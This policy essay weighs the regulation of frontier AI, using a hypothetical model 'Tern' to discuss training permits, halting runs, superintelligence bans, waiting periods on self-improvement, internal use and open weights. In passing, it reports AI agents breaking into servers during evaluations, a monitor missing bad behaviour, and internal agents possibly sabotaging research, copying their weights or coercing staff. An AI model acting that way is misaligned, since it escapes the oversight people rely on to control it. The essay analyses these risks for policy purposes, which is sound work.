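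OpenAI now wants to base capability thresholds on a version of this number. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, they propose that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. They consider perplexity, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and it equals *eᴸ* if the loss uses natural logarithms. Tern's forecast perplexity is about 6.7, so Tern would be as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 6.7 equally likely continuations. The largest of the small models has a perplexity of about 7.1.

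Perplexity is attractive as a basis for a permit because a developer can estimate it before training. But companies would have to measure it on the same text, in the same units, and keep that text out of their training data. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Hardly anyone could say what a fall in perplexity from 7.1 to 6.7 means for public safety.

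A particular skill may improve much less smoothly than the loss. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the break-in about 11% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 95%, about 60%. An error of a few percentage points in Larkfield's forecast for a single step could therefore hide whether a model will be unreliable or useful for hacking.

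Officials could instead approve the run in stages. Anthropic's original scaling policy of 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in methods. For Tern, that would mean a check after three of the twelve weeks. Larkfield could continue the run while evaluators tested a saved copy of the model. But the evaluators would have to give the copy some post-training and tools, or they would underestimate what it can do. If that took a month, Tern would be more than halfway through pre-training before they had results.

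A better place to stop is between pre-training and the long reinforcement-learning runs in which models practise acting as agents. By then evaluators can test the model, but it has not yet had months of practice with software tools. OpenAI's safety cases come before some of those runs.

Nuclear regulation splits the decision in a similar way. Under the traditional American procedure, a utility needs a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. Regulators can grant the construction permit while some safety questions are still open, provided the applicant has a research programme to resolve them and there is reasonable assurance that it will do so by the time construction ends. If the same procedure applied to Tern, a first permit would depend on security, containment and a plan for testing. A second permit, required before Tern was trained intensively as an agent, would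 depend on the test results.

The comparison has a few weaknesses. A reactor under construction has no fuel in it, while Tern becomes worth stealing before pre-training is finished. Engineers also understand how a reactor works before they build it. By the second decision, Larkfield would have spent most of its money, so it would press hard for approval. A refusal would not destroy what it had built, though, since Larkfield could store the weights securely and apply again with better safeguards.

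Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think judging models one at a time cannot work. As Common Dreams reports, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. They are right about the state of the science. But regulators would need the same knowledge to ban dangerous training, unless they used a crude measure such as compute and accepted that it would often be wrong.

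Even poor forecasts may be worth using if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose two of 100 proposed runs would end in disaster, and officials spot one of them but wrongly refuse a tenth of the harmless runs. They would refuse about eleven runs, ten of them by mistake, and let one disaster through.

If each mistaken refusal costs $5 billion, the mistakes cost about $50 billion. Preventing a $1 trillion disaster would easily justify that cost, but preventing a $10 billion accident would not. The figures are invented, but I suspect many people who argue about permits disagree mainly about the size of the disaster. The calculation assumes that nobody else trains the refused model and that a cheaper measure, such as better containment, would not have prevented the disaster.

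### Halting a run

Once training has begun, officials no longer depend on forecasts. They may know that an agent has reached the internet, that a monitor has been off for a week, or that Tern, only half trained, has already passed a threshold Larkfield expected it to stay below.

A mistaken halt also does less damage than a mistaken refusal. No customers rely on a model in training, and Larkfield regularly saves copies of the weights, so it can resume from the last copy. If its 26,500 chips cost $2 an hour each, a week's halt wastes about $9 million. This is a reason to let officials order a halt quickly on incomplete evidence, provided they have to justify it soon afterwards.

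Officials may not learn of an escape in time to stop it, for example if they read about it in a report three days later. Amodei's third principle might help by placing evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. The evaluators could come from the government or from private organisations it licenses. Amodei's plan does not depend on giving them the power to halt runs, but they would be well placed to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators. According to thezvi, however, the companies have not given them fully employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property.

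The worst of the July break-in happened during an evaluation, so a power over training runs alone would also have missed it. The law would need to cover both training runs and evaluations.

### Banning training above a set level

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also describes a pause on "advanced" AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

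Under the bill's penalties, a person could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action to dissolve the company and cancel its charter.

Penalties like these require a clear definition of superintelligence, but the sponsors have given two. Their summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models meet the first definition, while the second sets a higher bar. Both also cover a system capable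 of disempowering humanity, and nobody could safely test for that capability directly.

The pause would be easier to enforce at first, because officials would not have to judge each model. Its length would depend on how quickly the government could staff a new department and write the rules. Supporters may see a slow start as an advantage, but developers would have to wait without knowing when they could apply.

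The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported in September that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Even with the new Democratic majorities, a bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Altman and Brockman also want society to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and to loosen that limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they present the limit as a principle for shared industry standards. It has no number yet, and Altman calls it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

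Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks companies can build AI safely, expects great benefits from it and fears that authoritarian states would build it first. Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." They disagree about limits as well as speed. Amodei assumes that safeguards can catch up with each new level of ability, while Casar wants to prohibit a certain level even with safeguards.

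### Delay, secrecy and smaller rivals

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, calls pre-release approval a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where people queue for driving licences. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he warns that regulators of drugs and aircraft take years to approve new products and that China would win in the meantime. Requiring approval before training would raise the same problem at an earlier stage.

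How long permits would delay developers depends mostly on what needs one. Five or so frontier developers might start a few very large runs a year, which a competent office could handle. They also run a great many experiments, and requiring a permit for each would bring research almost to a halt. Anthropic's recent delay did not stop its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time. Still, he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

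Even a narrow rule could hinder some safety research. Anthropic learned something about the causes of the July break-in by training a model to cheat. An office that refused any run likely to produce bad behaviour would have refused that one. The law could exempt safety research, but then companies would have a reason to describe ordinary research as safety research.

An application would also contain much of what a rival or a foreign spy wants to know, including the model's design, the training data and the results of the small runs. If officials kept copies, thieves could steal the material from the government as well as from the company. Officials could instead read it at the company, as embedded evaluators would, but the public would then know little about why a run had gone ahead.

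Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that companies able to afford large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else. Hot Air makes a similar accusation and adds that many of the people qualified to inspect AI companies have ties to Anthropic.

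Amodei answers that the rules he supports would fall entirely or mainly on frontier companies. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that Anthropic's sample legislation set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, although the largest models now use about 10²⁷. If that is right, a permit law with the same threshold would cover many companies well behind the leaders. A higher threshold would exempt them, and the government could pay for the reviews of those it still covered. It would be harder to exempt small companies from the security rules, because a model is just as attractive to thieves if a small company trained it.

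## Use inside the company before release

Larkfield finishes training Tern in June and offers it to its first fifty customers in September. Its engineers use Tern every day in between. Because this use comes after training and before release, neither a permit for the training run nor a pre-release check constrains it.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research for eleven weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic was using three unreleased models to speed up its work, and had finished training them between July and October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. A rule that applied only from release would not have covered the three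 models while Anthropic was using them internally.

### More access and fewer safeguards

METR's January 2025 article *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues for earlier control. An AI agent inside a company could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. Testing just before release would come too late to prevent any of this. The article compares AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which have to take security measures long before anyone uses the results.

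The break-ins of 2026 support METR's point about timing, but they happened during training and testing, not while staff were using a finished model for ordinary work.

A model can often do more inside the company than its customers will ever let it do. Kwon and Casper note that developers internally use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Developers may also let a model give work to other models. Tern could therefore be more dangerous in July than in September, even if its weights are the same.

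On the other hand, Larkfield knows who its employees are, can record what they do with Tern and can switch it off without disrupting service to customers. Criminals also cannot get access by signing up. The case for controlling internal use therefore depends much less on misuse by strangers than on loss of control, disloyal staff and Tern's contribution to the next model.

A strict release rule could make the problem worse. If selling Tern requires a six-month review and using it internally requires nothing, Larkfield has a reason to keep Tern to itself and use it to develop a successor. The public would not benefit from the model, and independent researchers could not examine it.

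### What the laws cover

Stix and colleagues point out that outside researchers know least about systems used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper checked how four legal texts treated such systems as of January 2026. Tern is too small for the American texts to cover, so suppose here that Larkfield trained it with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns more than $500 million a year.

| Text | Does it reach Tern in July? | What officials would get |
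|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the use is "extensive" | A confidential risk summary every quarter, and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, on the same condition and with a link to New York | The same, plus the company's registration |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, if Larkfield uses Tern in the EU | A general description of safety procedures, and reports of serious incidents |
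| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a 2025 bill) | Partly | Code, data and weights, if officials know to ask |

In California, Larkfield must explain in its published safety framework how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review those assessments before it uses Tern extensively. But its public report on Tern is not due until release, because the law requires the report at deployment and defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

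A quarterly summary may also arrive too late. If Tern starts work on 1 July and helps finish a successor in 60 days, the successor will exist by the end of August. Officials might first read about the risks of using Tern a month later.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as letting companies design their own precautions while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is the weak part, because Kwon and Casper complain that officials receive only summaries. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

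The European Act is harder to interpret. It covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", but its rules for general-purpose models refer only to "placing on the market". Under a passage in the preamble, a model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model like Tern needs other software to edit code or run experiments, so Kwon and Casper think the Act would cover most models that companies actually use internally.

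The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption does not cover using AI to speed up commercial model development, though its boundaries are untested. They also find that the code of practice requires the detailed report on a model only when the developer places the model on the market.

The federal bill would let officials demand Tern's weights, but they would first have to know that Larkfield had a model worth asking about. New York's register partly solves this problem by showing officials which companies to watch, although it does not list the models those companies use. Requiring companies to notify officials when they start using a frontier model internally would fill that gap without giving officials the power to forbid that use.

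### The argument from recursive self-improvement

The most worrying internal use is building the next model. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system would build its successor without human involvement, and the successor would do the same. Amodei says today's models cannot do this but may be able to soon. The argument for state control does not require the loop to be fully automatic:

1. AI models do a growing share of AI research.
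2. Each generation therefore speeds up work on the next.
3. Human checking does not speed up equally.

Therefore the state should slow the loop.

The conclusion also relies on two claims from the general case for state authority: a poorly checked frontier model could do grave harm, and competition puts a company that waits alone at a disadvantage.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index supports the first premise. It rates research tasks from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works alone. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work that Claude leads rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area.

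Anthropic produced these ratings itself and acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge work done by AI. Claude could also lead a quarter of the tasks but account for much less than a quarter of the improvement if people still choose the few experiments that matter most.

### Whether research is speeding up

METR found better evidence for the second premise. It estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi compares this with Anthropic's earlier estimates, which were 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7 times later. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

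METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considers that number very uncertain.

Causes other than AI assistance could also explain the faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and linked it to reasoning models. A new kind of model can raise the pace of progress once without starting a feedback loop. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025. It warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index measures tasks whose results are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the improvement.

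Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Even a real doubling does not show that the loop can sustain itself. Suppose Larkfield takes 60 days to build a new model, and each model does its share of the research twice as fast as the last. If AI can speed up every part of the work, the rounds take 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 days, and so on. In this runaway case, all the rounds together take less than 120 days, however many there are.

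Now suppose that 30 of the original 60 days are computation that researchers cannot speed up. The rounds then take 60, 45, 37.5 and 33.75 days, and never less than 30, so Larkfield's pace at most doubles. Research may also get harder. If each new model requires twice as much work as the one before, researchers who work twice as fast only keep the pace constant.

The second premise has a weak and a strong version. Decent evidence from one company supports the weak version, that AI currently speeds up research. The strong version, that each round will keep shortening the next, depends on whether bottlenecks arise. METR saw no important limit in algorithms, computing power or data for the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it is not confident. Thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but the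 examples above show that such an extrapolation assumes a lot.

Outsiders cannot settle this from the published report, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern about publishing the evidence, but it does not apply in the same way to a regulator who reads it in confidence.

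### Whether checking keeps up

People directly check very little of what AI agents do inside Anthropic. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on its main internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. At ten seconds per decision, checking a billion would take about 17,000 people a month of full-time work. Software checks the decisions instead. It blocked about one in 47,000, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers.

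AI can speed up checking too. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, but about 12% of the portion used for research done by AI. That suggests safety researchers use AI at least as heavily as their colleagues. However, an AI checker may make the same mistake as the model it checks, as Anthropic's test monitors did with the Mythos 5 transcript.

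*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. This is plausible, but neither METR's figure for the pace of capabilities nor Anthropic's index of automation measures how fast checking improves.

Outside reviewers can at least test a company's account of these risks. METR (2026) reviewed the section on catastrophic risk from models automating research in Anthropic's February risk report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

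Someone who accepts all three premises could still prefer to speed up the checking. The state could require developers to spend, for example, 20% of their research computing power on safety. That would help if too few experiments are being run, but it would help less if too few people understand the results, since a company cannot train such people in a few weeks. A delay gives the company's existing experts more time.

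### What a waiting period would do

Amodei's proposed law would bar a company from using a new frontier model to improve future ones for 60 to 90 days after training. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from accelerating out of control. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it.

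If Larkfield needs *T* days to build a new model and must then wait *W* days before using it on the next, it completes *365 ÷ (T + W)* rounds a year. The table uses invented building times:

| Days to build a model | Rounds a year with no wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

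A fixed wait has little effect on slow development and a large effect on very fast development. Even if building a model took no time, Larkfield could complete only about four rounds a year with a 90-day wait, compared with 26 with a 14-day wait. The longer wait would therefore limit the speed of a runaway loop, while the shorter one would still allow a fast one.

The middle row may be the most realistic, since Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training within about four months. But the table leaves out the work Larkfield's previous model would do during the wait. If that model works half as fast as Tern, it does 45 days' worth of Tern's work on the next project during a 90-day wait, and Tern then finishes the remaining 15 days' worth. A round takes 105 days instead of 150, so Larkfield completes about 3.5 rounds a year instead of 2.4. With a 14-day wait it would complete about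 5.4, slightly fewer than with no wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the critical level once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days in total. Waiting 90 days for each would add about a year and a half, though Häggström wants development to stop altogether.

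The value of the wait depends on what people do during it. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 78 days, although it examined the company's research as a whole rather than one model. Evaluators could run many standard tests in 14 days but could hardly complete an inquiry that deep. A law could make the wait more useful by requiring an examination during it and letting the agency extend the wait if the examiners found a problem.

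### Enforcing the wait

Anthropic's wait starts after it has trained a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Larkfield could use Tern to design experiments all summer while making small adjustments to it and saying that training had not finished. A law could prevent this by forbidding the use of any saved copy for research until the wait is over.

Updates are harder to regulate. If every update restarts the waiting period, a company that updates its model every week can never use it for research, but if no update does, the company can make Tern far more capable without ever training a "new" model. Kwon and Casper describe the same problem in existing laws, which mostly let the developer decide when a change is big enough to matter. A better rule might restart the waiting period when a model's test results rise by a set amount.

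The law would also have to define the forbidden work. Anthropic's pledge covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Suppose an engineer who wants to save money asks Tern to fix a fault in the software that assigns jobs to chips. The repair will also speed up every later training run.

The exemption for safety work has a similar leak. If Tern finds a better way to stop agents from cheating in training, the next model may be both safer and better at finishing tasks. Removing the exemption would be worse, because the wait would then delay some of the safety work it is meant to allow time for. Larkfield could limit the leak by giving Tern only to a separate safety team and recording which results other teams use.

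Detecting violations might be easier than defining them. All agent actions on Anthropic's main platform already pass through a monitor, so the company could check which model had worked on which project. Officials outside the company cannot see this activity, since internal use involves no customers who might complain or write reviews, so inspectors would need access to the company's logs and computing clusters. A few employees running an unrecorded copy of a model could still escape notice unless a colleague reported them.

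### Rivals that do not wait

Freedom Bunker points out that 60 to 90 days would be a large share of the few months that usually separate the leading American developers. If Larkfield is 90 days ahead and waits alone, it may lose the whole lead, but the gap stays about the same if its rival must wait just as long after finishing its own model.

The effect of the wait depends on how the law defines a frontier model. If the wait applied only to a model better than any other in the industry, a rival could match the leader's model without having to wait, which would put the leader at a disadvantage. A threshold based on a fixed level of ability would avoid this. The law would also have to stop rivals from buying access to Tern during the wait and using it in their own research before Larkfield could.

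The rule would not apply to Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over them at rarely more than six to twelve months, which is about three to six rounds if both sides need 60 days to build a model. With a 90-day wait, American companies would complete 3.7 fewer rounds a year than Chinese companies that did not wait. At that rate, the lead would last ten to twenty months. It would last longer if the older models kept working during the wait, or if Chinese progress depended partly on copying American models. Infocom reports that Amodei wants stricter export controls to preserve the lead so that American companies can be more careful.

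## The risks of release, and the argument for regulating use alone

When Larkfield opens Tern to everyone in November, it no longer knows who is using the model or why. If Tern attracts ten million users and one in a million wants to do serious harm, ten such people have access to the model.

Larkfield can train Tern to refuse people who make dangerous requests, but they can keep asking. Suppose Tern refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time. Someone who rewords it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts are independent. Larkfield is better protected if it notices the attempts and closes the account, which it can do only while it hosts the model.

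Customers also connect Tern to systems that Larkfield has never seen, such as a hospital's appointment desk or a bank's payments. Once customers depend on Tern, withdrawing it does harm too. A flaw in Tern becomes a flaw in every product built on it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare this with the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Windows.

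If Larkfield publishes the weights in December, it gives up control of the copies, so it can't close accounts or reliably correct a flaw.

### Misuse, accidents and harm without a culprit

In misuse, the user intends the harm. A fraudster might ask Tern to write thousands of personalised scam emails. The state can prosecute the fraudster, make Larkfield watch for suspicious accounts, or help the targets protect themselves.

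An accident is different because nobody wants it. If a hospital connects Tern to its prescription system and Tern confuses two patients, the hospital has as much reason as anyone to prevent it from happening again. Product standards, inspections and liability suit this kind of harm fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. They think Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence.

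Some harm to society involves no crime or malfunction. A thousand employers might each lawfully decide to hire fewer junior staff because Tern can do the work. No test of Tern would reveal this, and there would be nobody to prosecute. Governments would have to respond with taxes, employment law, competition policy or public spending. They may act slowly, because such harm is hard to trace to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers still dispute how much damage social media feeds have done.

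Forbidding the release would prevent all three kinds of harm, but it would be an expensive way to prevent accidents that a hospital regulator could handle. The case for controlling release therefore depends mainly on misuse and on how much a model really helps people who intend harm. (A released agent might also do damage that no user wanted, as OpenAI's agents did before release.)

### Break-ins on a practice network

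Some of the best evidence on hacking comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts in April. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

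Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of them almost one time in five. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so the improvement is probably real.

The tests were easier than a real attack because AISI gave the models access to the network, no defenders were working against them, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks, but says it cannot tell how the model would do against good defences. The July break-in at Hugging Face showed that models can get into a real company's production servers, although that took hundreds of agents.

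Neither the simulation nor the break-in shows how often criminals use frontier models or how much more damage they do as a result. To find out, researchers would need to compare attackers who have a model with attackers who don't.

### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind for laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together modeled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

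| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the first row is one person. The difference in the second row looks more like a real benefit, but it narrowly missed the usual standard for ruling out chance. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

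Results from written tests are more alarming. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now do better than experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry and at troubleshooting laboratory work. But novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong, and some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

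The trial does not rule out that AI gives novices dangerous help. So few people completed the core tasks that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, and 12% of the others. Models have also improved since the summer of 2025, and the trial did not test what a trained biologist could do with AI.

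The trial may also overstate the danger in some respects. The participants had an equipped laboratory, and they did not have to buy materials without arousing suspicion or combine the separate tasks into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### The case for regulating use alone

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models, thinks the state should control what people do with models and leave their development alone. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was answering Anderljung and colleagues, who had suggested licences for frontier models. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position by a different route. Put together, their argument runs:

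1. A model that can do many useful things can also do harmful ones, and no developer can remove only the harmful ones.
2. Whether a particular use is harmful depends on facts that the model often cannot see.
3. The law already punishes people who commit fraud or break into computers, whatever tools they use.
4. Society protects itself better by strengthening what criminals attack than by trying to keep a general tool away from them.

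Therefore the state should regulate harmful uses and invest in defences, and should not control the development of general-purpose models.

Howard's examples of general tools are computers, pens and paper, rather than Ball's telephone. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Howard adds that if the makers of such tools were liable for every misuse, only large companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to make them. He wants the state to regulate high-risk applications instead, in fields such as medicine, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

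Narayanan and Kapoor support the second premise with an example. A criminal who plans to trick an employee by email may first ask a model to summarise the employee's public posts and then to write a friendly message. A salesperson might make the same requests. Only the criminal's own software, which joins the steps together, contains the plan. A model that refused every such request to avoid helping the criminal would be useless to the salesperson. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect against phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

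The example is convincing for email, but not every dangerous request looks so innocent. Hardly any customer needs complete instructions for making a pandemic virus. A company that hosts a model can also look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, so it may have information that isn't available to the model in any one of them.

On the fourth premise, Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, draws on the history of computer security. Automatic tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers can use these tools, but defenders have better access to their own systems and have often benefited more. In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments to track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not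 an attacker had used AI.

They call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They think a government intervention needs a stronger justification if it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people other than those doing harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. A licensing requirement for releasing models would have the first two features even if a legislature passed it.

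Howard worries most that a rule meant to make AI safe could give whoever controls it power over everyone else. If the public may use a powerful model only through a narrow, supervised service, the staff of a few companies will have abilities that nobody else has. Criminals and governments will then try to steal the full model, and ambitious people will try to take over the companies or the offices that regulate them.

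Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor all favor some rules. Howard would require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and sometimes to pass a safety check first. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements for developers. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

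### Users whom the law cannot reach

The third premise is true of a fraudster in Ohio with a bank account and a home address. It is much weaker if the fraudster lives in a country that refuses to extradite him, works for a foreign intelligence service, or expects to die in the attack. It also fails if an AI agent acts without any user intending harm. Developers now use models while developing them, so development can itself cause harm, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. This undermines Howard's argument that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it.

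AI-enabled crime can also overwhelm the police. Ball imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If each case took 20 hours to investigate, one day's frauds would occupy 25,000 investigators for a full eight-hour day, and the next day would bring another 10,000 frauds. The developer might be able to stop most of them by changing one filter. Ball thinks it is unjust for taxpayers to bear the whole cost of a problem that the developer could reduce so cheaply.

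He also questions whether regulating use is less burdensome than regulating developers. Many laws on use require every firm that uses AI in a sensitive field to assess the risks beforehand. That can mean new paperwork for every clinic and lender, while a rule for frontier developers affects a few wealthy companies.

A court can order a fraudster to return money, but some harms, such as an epidemic, cannot be repaired afterwards. This makes prevention more valuable, but does not settle where it should happen. Screening DNA orders could stop an attacker whom no court could reach, as long as suppliers in other countries also did it. This physical check does not depend on controlling any model. Hacking has no equivalent, because an attacker with a computer and a model needs to buy nothing else, which leaves the victim's own security as the last barrier.

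Many victims have poor security. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that American governments have invested far too little in protecting them. They blame slow and cumbersome policymaking, which they hope to improve. But if a hospital needs two years to replace its old software and a dangerous model arrives in six months, a resilience plan will not protect the hospital in the meantime.

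Kapoor and Narayanan allow that restricting access might help during that gap, and that tests before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They therefore disagree with supporters of release controls partly about how long a delay can last. They expect a permanent barrier to require ever more intrusive enforcement, and open-weight models are the clearest test of that prediction.

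### The extra risk from open weights

When Larkfield considers publishing Tern's weights, the relevant question is how much more harm people could do with them than with what they already have. This difference is called marginal risk. For one kind of attack it can be written as

*R = n × (p₁ − p₀) × H*

where *n* is the number of people who try each year, *p₁* is each one's chance of success with Tern, *p₀* is the chance with the best tools already available, and *H* is the harm from a success. Suppose 50 people try, a success costs $100 billion, and Tern raises the chance from 1% to 1.4%. The marginal risk is then $20 billion a year. If another open model already gives attackers a 1.35% chance, it is only $2.5 billion. These figures are invented, and the laboratory trial can't supply real ones because it measured separate tasks instead of attacks.

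Measuring marginal risk avoids blaming Tern for help an attacker could already get from a search engine, but it can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If ten developers in turn publish models that each raise an attacker's chance of success by 5% relative to the one before, each release looks minor, but together they raise it by 63%. Officials would need to compare each model with a fixed baseline as well as with its newest rival.

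Users of open weights can also remove the safeguards, often with little computing power, and some models have few safeguards to begin with. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open model from China's Moonshot AI. The model did not refuse to help with offensive hacking, but it was much worse at hacking than the leading American models.

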